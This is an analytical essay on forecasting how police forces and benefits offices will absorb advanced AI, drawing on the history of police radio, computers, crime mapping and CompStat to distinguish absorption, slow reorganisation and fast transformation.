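# Forecasting How Public Institutions Will Absorb Advanced AI

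## The three patterns a forecast must tell apart

Forecasts of AI in government try to predict what will be different in a police force, a benefits office or a ministry five years after it gets advanced AI. Advanced AI here means systems at least as capable as those of 2026, which can answer questions and also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. Sociologists and criminologists have studied police radios, computers, crime maps and data analysis for decades, and have mostly found that departments fit a new technology to the work they already do. Some AI forecasters, by contrast, expect AI to remake government within a few years.

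The systems are strong but uneven. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by how long the tasks they can finish would take a skilled person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models have reached about a working week and that this figure doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that progress is getting harder to measure. Gains are weaker where no computer can check the answer. METR's employees considered none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and draft summaries of research. The research institute Epoch AI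 tested models on some of its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best met 65% of the standard for human employees and did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needs judgement. Newer models followed in November, but Hong still found none that met the standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick considers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, but points out that in most jobs using a computer is one task among many.

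Predicting what such systems might do to a public body is easier if we start with routines, the settled ways of doing a piece of work that staff repeat without deciding afresh. Examples include a patrol officer reading a number plate to a dispatcher and waiting for the answer, or a benefits clerk checking a claimant's payslips against a table of income limits.

**Absorption** is the pattern in which an organisation adopts and uses a technology, but tasks, authority and results stay much as they were. Licence plate readers come close to a pure case. The criminologists Lum, Koper and Willis (2016) explain in *Understanding the Limits of Technology's Impact on Police Effectiveness* that police adopted the readers because they scan hundreds of plates in minutes, while officers had to pick out plates and type them in one by one. Officers are still looking for stolen cars, and case studies have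 not settled whether the readers reduce crime or help to solve more cases.

In **slow reorganisation**, a technology changes an institution's work or authority over decades, often in ways nobody planned. For example, police forces bought cars and radios to reach callers sooner, and over several decades answering calls became much of patrol work.

**Fast transformation** means that, within about five years, a technology changes who does the work, who decides or what the institution achieves. Suppose a benefits office lets AI agents decide nine in ten claims by 2031, while its former caseworkers hear only appeals. This would change both who does the work and who decides, even if every claimant received the same money as before.

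The two slower patterns, absorption and slow reorganisation, can look identical after five years. A force that bought radios and still patrolled much as before might have been absorbing them for good, or might have been a few years into a long change. A five-year forecast can therefore distinguish fast transformation from the other two fairly well, but to help distinguish absorption from slow reorganisation, it needs early signs that work or authority is shifting.

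### Why so much of the evidence is about police

Part of the reason is money. In 1967 a US presidential commission on crime called for more science and technology in law enforcement, and federal grants followed. Colton (1979), in *Police and Computer Technology*, cites $143 million of federal block grants for law enforcement telecommunications in the three and a half years to January 1975, before any matching money from the states. The Justice Department's research arm also paid scholars to find out what became of such equipment. It funded the study of police computing that Colton led at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the work of Lum and colleagues, and the fieldwork behind Willis, Mastrofski and Weisburd (2007), *Making Sense of COMPSTAT*. Police are also convenient to study. They count calls, arrests and response times, and the United States has thousands of separate departments,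 so a researcher can watch many of them adopt the same device at different times.

Policing alone is still a narrow base for a forecast. Much of a patrol officer's day goes on family quarrels, accidents, lost property and other matters handled in person. A benefits office receives documents, applies rules to them and issues decisions, which is much nearer to what current models do well, so applying police results directly to a benefits office may lead a forecaster to expect too little change. The police evidence is also largely American, and its most detailed parts come from a few places. Lum and colleagues studied two departments and warn against generalising from them. Willis and colleagues point to research on criminal courts, schools, community colleges and public utilities, where similar constraints limited change. That research makes it less likely that resistance to change is peculiar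 to the police, but it does not give the share of public bodies that changed anyway, which is the number a forecaster needs most.

### Two theories of adoption

CompStat is a management system in which senior commanders question precinct commanders about crime maps and statistics. The New York City Police Department introduced it in 1994, and other departments quickly copied it. Willis and colleagues used its spread to compare two theories of why organisations adopt new structures and technologies.

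According to the technical theory (also called technical/rational), an organisation supplies a well-specified product or service, and its surroundings reward it for doing so efficiently. It therefore adopts what improves results and arranges its work accordingly. William Bratton, the commissioner who brought in CompStat, talked in these terms when he said he wanted to run the department like a profit-making business, with lower crime as the profit. If the technical theory holds, a department adopts a system in response to a real problem such as rising crime, then changes its organisation a good deal, holds everyone down to the patrol officer to account, and measures whether its responses work. Where the system fails, the causes should be technical, such as bad planning or too little training.

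The institutional theory starts with organisations whose product is hard to specify, whose methods are uncertain and which face little or no competition. Many public services fit that description, and police forces certainly do. The press, community groups and public officials cannot easily tell whether such an organisation is doing its job well, so they judge it by whether it looks and behaves as they think an organisation of its kind should. Meeting those expectations gives it legitimacy, which brings money and a better chance of survival. Under pressure to meet them, a police force may buy an AI system because an admired force has bought one, because professional experts recommend it, or because a ministry has made it a condition of a grant.

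When a new structure that looks proper gets in the way of daily work, organisations often keep it visible but separate from the work it is supposed to change. Sociologists call this decoupling. A police force might set up an AI strategy board, publish a policy and put a live dashboard on the wall of its headquarters, while sergeants go on drawing up patrol rosters from last month's. Decoupling need not involve deceit, since the staff who run the dashboard may believe in it and the sergeants may never have had a reason to look at it.

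The institutional theory allows for fast adoption. A public body under pressure to look modern may adopt AI very quickly, and its speed then reflects that pressure more than its work. If AI licences spread through a government in two years, that would fit both the theory of fast transformation and the institutional theory, which predicts that a fashionable technology can spread quickly while changing little. The two theories differ on whether the body will go on to change its core routines and measure outcomes.

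Willis and colleagues think both theories can be true, since both kinds of pressure can shape the same structure. The question in each case is how strong each pressure is. In the three departments they visited, the institutional theory explained more, though they also saw modest real gains in managers' accountability and in the use of crime data. The balance could well differ elsewhere. The technical theory fits an office that can count correct decisions per day better than it fits a patrol division, because outsiders can inspect the office's output.

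### What staff think the technology is for

Both theories concern an organisation's dealings with its surroundings and leave open how its members understand a new system. *Technological Frames* (Orlikowski and Gash, 1993) defines a technological frame as the assumptions, expectations and knowledge through which members of an organisation understand a technology. A frame covers what the technology is, what it is for, when to use it and what will follow from using it.

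Different groups often hold different frames. Technologists tend to see a tool to design and deploy, managers a way to change the business and earn a return, and users some immediate help with today's task. Trouble comes when the frames differ on something important, for instance when managers expect a system to transform the company while staff think it is meant to speed up and control their work. One of the two researchers watched a project go wrong this way. Some staff came to the design meetings expecting small changes to their existing system, while the consultants thought their job was to build new technology around a redesigned work process. Communication broke down, users took little part in the design, and the project eventually stopped.

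Lum and colleagues studied two large American police departments between 2011 and 2013 and found that officers saw technology mostly through a frame of efficiency, which crowded out most other frames. In one department, 75% of patrol officers agreed that information technology helped them identify and locate people, but only 47% agreed that it helped them reduce crime when they were not answering calls. In the other, the figures were 94% and 69%. In interviews, officers mostly used "effective" to mean quick, or good at finding suspects. These perceptions cannot establish what the technology caused, but they suggest that officers might use a more powerful system for the same tasks, such as asking an AI agent for a suspect's address when it could look for patterns in a year of burglaries.

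Frames can shift, however. In one of the departments, officers in a specialist unit were trained in problem-solving and dealt constantly with the crime analysts, and they did see analysis as a way to prevent crime. So a forecaster predicting how an AI system will affect a police force should look at the training and incentives that come with it as well as the model.

### Four levels of effect

If an institution can adopt a technology for show, or adopt it in earnest but use it for its old purposes, "adopted" is a poor summary of what happened. In his study of police computing, Colton used a more detailed test, asking whether the technology works, improves information, improves service, and shifts power.

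The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A police force of 1,000 officers buys an AI tool that drafts incident reports from body-worn camera audio. The force says it wants officers to start most reports from a draft.

*Does it work?* By Colton's standard, a technology works if it stays in operation for a period of years and meets the objectives the buyer set at the start. After three years, the tool is still running, and officers start 85% of reports from its drafts. The tool meets this standard, and the chief can truthfully tell the city council that the force has adopted AI.

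*Does it improve information?* Colton means improvements such as faster processing, more complete or more accurate data, lower cost and wider distribution. The invented force sees no improvement. The minutes officers save on typing go to reading and correcting the draft, supervisors send back as many reports as before, and the licence fee cancels the small saving in overtime.

*Does it improve service?* Colton separates process measures, such as how long a caller waits, from outcome measures, such as whether the help did any good. The invented tool has freed no time, so callers wait as long as before and detectives solve the same share of cases. Even a tool that sped things up might not improve outcomes. Kansas City gave its officers fast computer checks on stolen cars and wanted persons, and the average officer went from 36 checks a month in January 1970 to 250 in 1975. A former chief then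 reported an overload of stolen-car checks, which threatened to draw officers away from preventive patrol and other work.

*Does it shift power?* Colton defines a power shift as a gain or loss in someone's ability to make decisions, often at another person's expense. He includes changes in staffing and structure, and people's loss of control over information about themselves. The answer for the invented force is again no, because the officer still decides what goes into the report, the sergeant still approves it, and nobody's job changes.

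So the claim of adoption is true only at the level of operation. If the force instead allowed the system to close reports of minor theft by itself, authority over those cases would pass from officers to the software and to whoever sets its rules, even if waiting times and detection rates did not change. The direction of such a shift needs its own forecast. Colton thought that computers might tend to centralise police departments, but several chiefs told him the opposite, because district commanders with better information could make more decisions themselves.

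The levels also give the three patterns a more exact shape:

| Pattern | Works | Improves information | Changes service or power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Yes | Sometimes | Little or not at all | However long one waits |
| Slow reorganisation | Yes | Usually | Yes, often unplanned | Decades |
| Fast transformation | Yes | Usually | Yes | About five years |

Absorption, the top row, is sometimes a failure. One police data manager told Colton that after millions of dollars of spending "there's still an awful lot of garbage" coming out of police computers. But absorption can also protect people. Suppose a benefits office buys a system that flags claims as probable fraud, and many of the flags are wrong. If caseworkers use their discretion, the freedom to decide individual cases, to keep reading the files and paying honest claimants, those people keep getting money they would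 have lost in an office that had rebuilt its work around the flags. If the system is accurate, the caseworkers' old habits instead keep people waiting for money the state owes them. Which pattern occurs and whether it is good are separate questions, and a forecaster who mixes them will tend to predict whatever they hope for or fear.

### Turning a vague question into a checkable one

"Will AI transform policing?" is too vague to forecast as it stands, because two people could watch the same five years and give opposite answers in good faith. A forecaster can make it forecastable by specifying in advance which bodies the question covers, the deadline, the level of effect, the threshold, and the source used to judge the outcome.

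A forecaster might first ask whether, by 31 December 2031, at least ten of the fifty largest city police departments in the United States will have a written policy that allows software to close a theft report without a person deciding to close it. Documents that the departments publish or release under public-records laws would settle the question. The forecaster should write down the list of fifty departments now, ranked by number of officers at the end of 2026, to prevent later disputes. The question is at the level of power because it concerns who decides. People can dispute the threshold of ten only before the date.

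The question is still flawed because of decoupling. A department might have such a policy on paper and never use it, or might have written it to please a mayor. A better version would require that software closed at least a fifth of the department's theft reports in 2031 without a person's decision. That figure is harder to obtain, and the forecaster has to say beforehand how to count a department that will not release it. The source also matters, because where institutions are rewarded for looking modern, their own announcements that they use AI are weak evidence that they do.

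Questions about service are safer when they use a measure close to the work itself. Colton advises against using the crime rate for police, because season, unemployment, neighbourhood change and reporting rules all affect it, and he thought that crediting a computer system with the result took an unwarranted leap of faith. For a benefits office, one could ask whether the agency's published statistics will show a median time from claim to decision in 2031 that is less than half the 2025 figure. The agency might still achieve this by rejecting claims hastily, and Colton had noticed that whatever is easiest to count tends to get too much weight. A second question, about the share of decisions that claimants overturn on appeal, would therefore be a sensible companion.

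The right odds often differ widely between narrow questions about the same tool. A forecaster could consistently think it nearly certain that most large police forces will use AI to draft reports by 2031, and unlikely that many will let it close a case.

Colton's own surveys come close to the form. In 1971 he asked police departments whether they expected to be using a computer by 1974, and in 1974 he ran a second survey to check. Computer use had grown about half as much as the departments predicted. Nobody could have worked that out if he had only asked them whether computers would transform the police.

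## Past cases: police radio and telephone, 1880 to 1970

Forecasters can test their expectations against technologies whose history is known. Police telephones and radios are a useful first case because the records run long enough to show what happened after every department had them. In *How the Public Became the Caller*, Gillooly and Thacher (2024) used archives, including field notes that American Bar Foundation researchers took inside police departments in 1956 and 1957. They conclude that the new equipment gradually gave private callers the power to decide what the police attend to, without anyone having planned it.

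### From alarm boxes to car radios

In the nineteenth century, American patrol officers mostly looked for problems themselves. They checked that shop doors were locked, moved loiterers along and arrested drunks. They took orders from sergeants and precinct (police district) commanders, and neighbourhood politicians had considerable influence over both. A resident who needed an officer at once had to shout, find one in the street or run to the station.

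In 1880 Chicago's police set up alarm boxes in booths on street corners and sold private ones to homes and businesses for $30. Pulling a lever summoned an officer. The police gave keys to the booths only to "respectable citizens", and a key stayed stuck in the booth until an officer arrived. Every key had a number, so the police could trace a false alarm to the key's owner and fine him $50. Within a decade Milwaukee, Detroit, Boston and many other cities had installed similar systems. Milwaukee kept its boxes locked to the general public until the late 1940s, when it opened them only because telephone operators had gone on strike.

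Private telephones gradually took over from the boxes. Fewer than one in ten households had a telephone in 1900, nearly four in ten by the late 1920s, and well over half by 1950. At first this changed patrol little, because a station that received a call had no quick way to reach an officer on the street. Departments kept reserve officers waiting at the station, told patrolmen to ring in every hour, or fitted street boxes with lights and bells to signal them.

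Detroit's police commissioner, William Rutledge, began experimenting with radio in 1921. *The Dragnet* (Cohen, 2013) reports that federal regulators at first required the police radio station to broadcast some entertainment, so it played "Yankee Doodle Dandy" before sending out patrol cars. Detroit had a workable system by 1928. By 1940 essentially all cities of 100,000 people or more had radios in their police cars, and a 1949 survey of 904 cities with more than 10,000 people found them in 884. Adoption was almost complete about 20 years after the first working system.

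### What the police wanted and what callers asked for

Police leaders wanted to catch criminals in the act. In 1880, Chicago officials imagined shopkeepers summoning an officer before a thief could leave, and chiefs and consultants gave the same reason for buying radios in the 1930s. Detroit's police advertised 600 important arrests, made an average of 80 seconds after the radio message, and early adopters elsewhere claimed that radio could cut crime by as much as 75%. The 80-second average covered only calls that ended in an arrest, so it didn't show how often calls led to one. Commanders also liked being able to keep track of their officers. Cohen shows that many writers of the time assumed patrolmen would wander uselessly unless headquarters directed them.

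Callers mostly wanted help with things other than the burglaries, robberies, thefts and assaults that officials had talked about. In 1932 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department borrowed radio equipment from the city police for a pilot, and its consultants recorded what happened on each of the first 105 radio runs. Leaving aside about a dozen administrative errands, nearly a quarter were disturbances such as loud parties. A dozen were about traffic, ten about suspicious people, five about medical problems, four about fires and three about troublesome dogs. About 20 of the 105 resembled the crimes officials had talked about, and some of those came to nothing, including a reported burglary in which a dog had chewed up the curtains. Two runs led to an arrest, both for fights.

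The pilot was small and its result could be a fluke, but reports from other places fit it. In 1936 supporters of a radio system for Essex County, New Jersey, asked several large cities whether radio had brought in more calls, and every one said it had. St Louis reported that people now depended on the police to stop petty arguments. In 1941 Boston's finance commission complained that radio cars were answering calls about noisy newsboys and boys chasing a chicken. The pattern has lasted. Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropic organisation, cites a recent study of Austin, Texas, in which 21.5% of people who called the emergency number 911 reported a crime. The Austin and 1932 counts use different categories, so the close match between them is partly luck.

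Most police leaders had this information but gave it little attention. The Los Angeles report covered mileage, response times and transmitters over several pages but did not discuss why so many calls concerned parties and dogs. In Essex County, supporters of radio were pleased with their survey because the cities that gave a figure reported that calls had risen by 30% or less, which the system could handle. The supporters had considered the equipment's capacity without asking whether the police should be answering the calls.

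### The officers who said no

For some decades, the large volume of telephone calls changed police work less than one might expect, because officers at the station could refuse them. In many departments, a precinct desk lieutenant or sergeant answered the telephone along with his other duties and decided whether to send a car. He knew what other work the precinct had and often put that work first.

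The American Bar Foundation's researchers watched one such lieutenant in Detroit for two hours and left a tape recorder on another's desk for an hour. The two lieutenants refused to send a car for half the calls for service. When a woman reported two men arguing in her home, a lieutenant asked whether they had knives. She said no, and he told her to call back if they started to fight. Another woman said she was going to kill her husband and wanted the police to remove him. The lieutenant replied that the man had a right to live in his own home. Gillooly, who worked for two years as an emergency call-taker, says that dispatchers would send an officer to calls like these today.

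Three hours in one busy city cannot give a national refusal rate, and Gillooly and Thacher think quieter departments probably turned away fewer people. The old filter could also do harm. Detroit's lieutenants regarded domestic abuse as a private matter and repeatedly turned away women whose husbands abused them. But the lieutenants were still exercising authority over police work almost 30 years after their department introduced the radio car.

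### How the filter disappeared

Reformers removed it in stages because they wanted to move authority from the precincts to headquarters, partly to weaken the politicians who influenced precinct commanders. Their reasons had little to do with callers. Radio let every car on patrol act as a reserve, and residents could now telephone instead of walking to a station, so dozens of cities closed precinct stations. Consultants urged other cities to publish one telephone number for the whole city and to let headquarters send out cars without consulting the precinct. O. W. Wilson, a police chief in Wichita who became the most influential figure in American policing, also thought central dispatch would produce more accurate crime figures, since precinct staff would find it harder to leave embarrassing crimes unrecorded.

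Wilson's mentor, August Vollmer, argued in a 1940s report for Portland that calls should go to the precinct's desk commander, who knew local conditions and could fit emergencies in with the officers' other work. Wilson answered such objections by saying that dispatchers did not really command anyone. He compared them to a chief's secretary passing on an order, because they only applied rules that senior officers had written.

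Rules about what counted as an emergency fit for the radio barely existed. When someone asked a lieutenant to define one at a national meeting of police chiefs in 1937, he mentioned stolen cars and burglars, said he preferred not to be exact, and added that private conversations between officers did not qualify. Dispatchers therefore made decisions constantly, while managers could use Wilson's theory to treat the job as clerical.

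Departments then gave the job to civilians, often women, whose judgement on police matters many officers did not trust. When West Allis, Wisconsin, hired women as radio operators in the mid-1950s, it told them to pass every call for police service to the desk sergeant, who would decide what to do. Later centralisation ended such arrangements, leaving the civilians with no sergeant to ask and no authority to refuse calls. After San Francisco moved to civilian call-takers in 1972, they immediately forwarded more calls to the police and settled far fewer themselves. Jonathan Rubinstein, who studied the Philadelphia police from 1969 to 1971, wrote that neither the person answering the telephone nor the dispatcher could decide whether to send a car. Call-takers still screen out some calls, but Gillooly and Thacher date the modern system to about 1970.

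Kelling and Moore (1988), in *The Evolving Strategy of Policing*, give more weight to deliberate choice than to accident in explaining this result. They argue that reforming chiefs promoted rapid response as a way to control crime, and that this promotion largely created the public's supposed need for it. When residents kept calling their local station, some departments disconnected its number. This account explains why departments encouraged people to call, but it does less to explain the calls about dogs and parties in 1932, decades before the campaigns for 911. The chiefs also wanted to narrow police work to crime, yet the system they promoted brought in every other kind of problem as well. So they probably intended the public to call more, but did not intend callers to set police priorities.

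### Did fast response catch criminals?

Police departments justified radios, and later faster cars and more officers, by saying that arriving quickly leads to arrests. For decades hardly anyone tested this claim, and the first systematic test, done for a presidential commission in 1967, had usable response times for only 70 crimes.

The Kansas City Police Department's *Response Time Analysis* (1977) was much more thorough. Civilian observers rode with officers in high-crime districts and timed them, analysts timed the recorded telephone and radio traffic, and interviewers asked callers how long they had waited before calling. The sample contained 949 calls about serious crimes. Officers made an arrest at the scene in 113 of them, but in 78 of those cases speed was not the reason, usually because a guard or another citizen had already caught the suspect or because somebody knew the suspect's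 name or address. That left 35 calls, or 3.7% of the sample, in which fast response could account for the arrest.

The main reason was that people discovered most of the crimes after the offender had gone. Of the 582 crimes discovered this way, one led to an arrest because of quick response. Callers took a median of 6 minutes 17 seconds to report a crime, longer than the median time to dispatch a car (2 minutes 50 seconds) or for the officer to travel to the scene (5 minutes 34 seconds). Fast response did help when somebody noticed a burglary in progress, producing an arrest in 12 of 35 cases.

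Many police chiefs said that Kansas City was a special case, so Spelman and Brown (1981), in *Calling the Police*, used four other cities, Jacksonville, Peoria, Rochester and San Diego, to repeat the part of the study about citizens' delays. They interviewed more than 4,000 people about some 3,300 serious crimes, and the results were almost identical from city to city. Fast response led to an arrest in 2.9% of reported serious crimes. According to the full report, reissued by the National Institute of Justice in 1984, the chance of such an arrest was about 35% if a victim or witness called during the crime and about 10% if they called a minute afterwards. Waiting five minutes was no better than waiting an hour. Even if nobody delayed, fast response would produce arrests in no more than 7% of serious crimes.

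These figures are from the 1970s, and Verlaan examines whether they still hold in a later thesis that criticises the standard view of rapid response. Mobile phones could have made them out of date, but the effect may be small, because Spelman and Brown found that the lack of a phone had delayed few people. Always having one at hand would have added about one arrest per thousand crimes. Indecision about whether to call the police at all prevented more arrests than any other cause of delay.

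The reaction to the research is as useful to a forecaster as the numbers. Gary Hayes, who directed the police research organisation behind the four-city study, wrote in its preface that little had changed after Kansas City. Accepting the finding would have meant radically changing how departments worked, with unknown results, and chiefs' jobs were not secure enough for them to take the risk. Hayes thought shrinking budgets eventually pushed departments to look for other ways of handling calls. By then, answering every call quickly had become routine and no longer depended on the reason police had first given for it.

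### When to stop the clock

The history supports two readings. In the first, police absorbed the radio into work they already did. They bought it to catch offenders after someone reported a crime, and precinct officers still decided which calls mattered. Kelling and Moore describe a similar pattern with early police cars, which departments used to carry officers between beats, so that patrols covered more ground in the same way as before.

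The other reading is that departments reorganised slowly. By about 1970, precinct commanders had lost much of their control over what patrol officers did all day, headquarters had taken over dispatching, and callers determined a large part of the work. Departments then fitted later technology to this routine, buying 911 systems and computer-aided dispatch (software that helps send out cars) to answer calls faster. Lum and colleagues found an efficiency frame among officers in 2011 to 2013, which is also what one would expect in departments that had organised patrol around calls.

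The two readings fit different dates. Police adopted radio in about 20 years, but the change in authority took about 40. In 1933, five years after Detroit's first working system, radio was new and popular, and precinct officers were still in charge. In 1949 nearly every city had radio, and many precinct officers were still in charge. A forecaster who stopped looking then could easily have concluded that police had finished absorbing radio, and would have missed the change in authority.

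The 40 years are approximate. Cities changed at different times, and counting from Chicago's alarm boxes would give 90. If the police were mainly waiting for households to get telephones, which most did not have until the 1940s, a technology that reaches people through phones and computers they already own could change authority much sooner. If the delay came mainly from slow reorganisation, it could be just as long this time. The evidence points more to the second explanation. Detroit's lieutenants were still refusing calls in 1956, when most households had a telephone, and in San Francisco more calls went through to the police as soon as civilians took over the switchboard. San Francisco is only one city, but it suggests that authority can shift quickly once an organisation changes who makes the decision, even if it takes decades to make that change.

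A technology may never reorganise the institution that absorbs it, however long one waits. Historians study the police radio partly because so much followed from it, so it cannot show how often absorbed technologies lead to reorganisation. It does suggest that when a police force or benefits office buys an AI system to sort incoming requests, the purchase date may matter less than the date when staff lose the authority to overrule the sorting.

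## Past cases: police computers, crime maps and CompStat

Police chiefs who bought radios in the 1930s made large claims for them, but few said when they expected results. Police computing is a better case for testing forecasts, because Colton could check the departments' 1971 predictions for 1974. He also asked which tasks the departments used computers for. His second questionnaire went to 410 departments in cities of more than 50,000 people, and 325 replied.

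In 1971, 44% of departments in cities of that size used a computer, and another 24% expected to have one by 1974, a forecast of 68%. The actual figure in 1974 was 56%, a rise of 12 percentage points instead of the expected 24. Colton's short 1979 report gives the 1974 result as 193 of 326 departments, which would be 59%. The longer 1977 version gives 183 of 325, or 56%, and its breakdowns by region and by city size both add up to 183, so the 56% is right and the counts in the short report are wrong.

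Colton thought that differences in who filled in the two questionnaires might explain some of the gap. He put more weight on people's tendency to overestimate growth, and suspected that some departments had also become more careful about computers. Despite the missed forecast, departments in 1974 still expected to reach 74% by 1977. Only departments in the West seemed to have matched their forecast, at 73%, but the match is doubtful because the regional forecasts included cities of 25,000 to 50,000 people, where police computers were rare, and the 1974 survey left those cities out.

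### Routine and non-routine uses

How far departments fell short of the growth they announced depended heavily on what the computer was for, so halving every announced figure would be too crude a correction for this optimism.

Colton called a use routine when the computer did a repetitive job that relied on prescribed data and that staff had usually done by hand, such as checking a number plate against a list of stolen cars. In a non-routine use, the computer helps someone make a decision that has no fixed procedure, such as where to put patrol cars on a Friday night, and that person still has to judge the output. Colton regarded the two as ends of a spectrum. Crime statistics fall in between, because collecting them is routine but commanders may use them in non-routine decisions.

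The table gives the number of applications that departments reported in each area. The last column divides actual growth by predicted growth.

| Use | Type | In use, 1971 | Predicted for 1974 | In use, 1974 | Share of predicted growth achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic records | Routine | 162 | 313 | 280 | 78% |
| Patrol inquiries (warrants, stolen property) | Routine | 180 | 318 | 280 | 72% |
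| Crime statistics | Mostly routine | 177 | 380 | 315 | 68% |
| Jail arrests and intelligence files | Routine | 40 | 123 | 91 | 61% |
| Police administration | Routine | 192 | 383 | 298 | 55% |
| Resource allocation | Non-routine | 111 | 242 | 258 | 112% |
| Criminal investigation | Non-routine | 34 | 192 | 75 | 26% |
| Computer-aided dispatch | Non-routine | 10 | 71 | 15 | 8% |

These percentages are rough because the departments that replied in 1974 were not exactly the same ones that replied in 1971. But the differences are too large for this to explain all of them. In every routine use, departments achieved more than half of the growth they had predicted. They planned 61 new dispatch systems, but the number in use rose by only five.

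Patrol inquiries had spread quickly because they were safer and more convenient for officers, who want to know whether a car is stolen before walking up to it. They also fitted what officers already did. The Oakland, California, police department put computer terminals in half its patrol cars in 1971 and 1972. Officers with terminals made more than seven times as many information requests as the others and were three times as productive in making warrant arrests and recovering vehicles. Federal grants also helped, although Colton thought they sometimes drew in departments with no real wish to understand the technology.

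Dispatch systems had none of these advantages. A sophisticated system needs a computer file of the city's geography, and only 44 departments in the 1974 survey had a working file. Colton concluded that departments had not understood how much time and money the systems would take. He also expected patrol officers to resist the systems, which were designed to strengthen headquarters' command over cars on the road. In both surveys, departments had ranked dispatch fourth in importance among the eight uses, so the importance they gave a use did not reliably predict whether they would get it.

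Resource allocation, which means deciding how many officers to put where and when, was the exception. Departments had expected it to make up 12% of their computer applications by 1974, and it made up 16%. The gap is partly due to other uses falling short of their forecasts, which shrank the total. The number of resource allocation applications was only about 7% above forecast.

In the 1974 survey, 147 departments described how they assigned officers, and 70 of them used no mathematical technique. Another 50 used some version of a "hazard formula", which scores areas by such things as crimes and calls for service. Only 27 used a computer simulation or another advanced method. Of the departments without a mathematical method, 60% still used a computer to collect and store figures on police work. Colton explains that "resource allocation" in his surveys generally meant consulting tables of crime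 statistics, so the one non-routine use that exceeded its forecast was close to routine in most departments.

### What officers did with crime maps

By the late 1990s, software could turn such tables into coloured maps. According to *Chasing Ghosts?*, a study of British policing, a survey completed in May 1999 found that 44% of British police services could distribute maps of crime locations to their local commands. The study gives the usual argument for mapping, that it can reveal crime patterns that traditional methods would miss.

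The sociologist Peter Manning's *The Technology of Policing* (2008) draws on fieldwork on mapping in three American police departments: Boston, Washington and a medium-sized city he calls Western City. In an earlier article on Western City, *Technology's Ways* (2001), he rated the potential of crime analysis and mapping above that of any other recent innovation in policing. He argued that, together with problem-solving, they could have shifted police from answering calls to anticipating and preventing trouble.

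Western City had used crime mapping for barely a year, and its databases were incompatible. The department also lacked supporting infrastructure, people with the right skills and an easy way to distribute information. It could store almost any amount of data, but staff had limited time to enter it. A supporter of the technology could reasonably argue that money, training and a few more years would fix all of these problems.

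Boston is a better test of that answer, because its police department had online databases and processed all its reports electronically. Manning's article *Police Technology* (winter 2004–05) describes the department's two-hour crime analysis meetings, held twice a month. Civilian analysts projected maps and charts on a large screen, and officers from two districts presented their problems after rehearsing with the analysts. The commissioner and then other senior commanders questioned the officers.

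The discussion focused on what the police should do that day, and the answer was mostly uniformed patrol. Commanders paid attention to sudden rises in crime but not to falls, steady levels or long-term trends. When somebody asked why crimes were happening in a place, officers replied with impressions and stories, which the others accepted as evidence. Nobody asked how long a hot spot (a cluster of crimes on the map) had been there or how anyone would know whether a response had worked.

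Manning's explanation starts with the maps, on which a cluster of marks may combine crimes by different offenders against different victims over a week or a year, and may be a statistical fluke. The maps do not show repeat offending or repeat victims. Officers therefore have to interpret the marks using what they already know about the area and what they have done there before. The meetings reinforce this, because their fixed format and the authority of senior officers limit what people discuss and for how long. Manning (2003) argues more generally in *Policing Contingencies* that information technology had a limited effect because the basic structure of policing, in which officers assess the situations they meet on routine patrol, had stayed the same.

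Manning observed meetings, and he says their effect on crime, management and public satisfaction remained unclear. A map could improve police work without producing new tactics. If it led a commander to send the usual patrol car to a better-chosen street, thefts there might fall, but an observer in the meeting room would see only the usual response.

### CompStat and its spread

Boston's meetings resembled New York's CompStat meetings, which did not depend on advanced computing. Burrington (2018), in *Policing Is an Information Business*, recalls that commanders pushed pins into paper maps in CompStat's early years. She regards the later mapping and analysis tools mainly as a sales pitch for a style of management.

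Researchers at the Police Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, identified six elements of that style. The department commits to a clear mission, usually reducing crime (mission clarification). Commanders answer to their superiors for what happens in their areas (internal accountability). District commanders, rather than the heads of specialist squads, control the people needed in their districts (geographic organisation of command). The department can move officers quickly when a new problem appears (organisational flexibility). It uses up-to-date figures to find problems and check whether responses worked (data-driven problem identification and assessment). Commanders choose the response most likely to succeed, even if police have not traditionally used it (innovative problem-solving).

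The same project surveyed 515 of the larger American police agencies, and 86% replied. *Reforming to Preserve* (Weisburd et al., 2003) reports that a third had adopted a programme like CompStat, only about five years after it began in New York, and another quarter planned to. If every agency carried out its plans, the share would reach 58% within a few years. Counting only half of the plans, as Colton's surveys suggest, would give about 45%. That may be too harsh, since a department can hold CompStat meetings without waiting for a computer system.

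CompStat's estimated 10–90% interval, the time an innovation takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final level of adoption, is about ten years. Two-thirds of the agencies had not adopted CompStat when surveyed, so most of the curve behind this estimate is a projection.

Weisburd and colleagues also compared police departments with and without CompStat. A commander who did not know the crime patterns in his area risked being replaced in 67.6% of departments with CompStat and 46.3% of those without it. CompStat is also supposed to give middle managers more freedom to choose their tactics, but the two groups differed little on minor problems, where 90% of departments with CompStat and 86% of those without it gave managers that freedom.

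### Inside three departments

Willis and colleagues then looked at what such answers meant in practice. They chose three departments that had scored high on CompStat in the national survey, so that a half-finished programme would not explain what they found. The departments were Lowell, Massachusetts (260 officers), Minneapolis (919) and Newark, New Jersey (1,445). All three had started CompStat between 1996 and 1998, and the researchers visited in 2000 and 2001. They watched 36 department-level CompStat meetings, held 70 formal interviews and surveyed 450 patrol officers.

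The three departments put much more effort into learning how New York ran CompStat than into finding out whether it worked. Officers from Minneapolis toured New York precincts, and Newark's chief hired two of CompStat's designers. No rigorous study of its effect existed at the time, but none of the people interviewed doubted that it cut crime. Rising crime is a weak explanation for why the departments adopted it, because overall crime had been stable or falling in all three cities, although the murder rate in Minneapolis had risen from an average of 16 per 100,000 people in 1992–94 to 22 in 1995–97.

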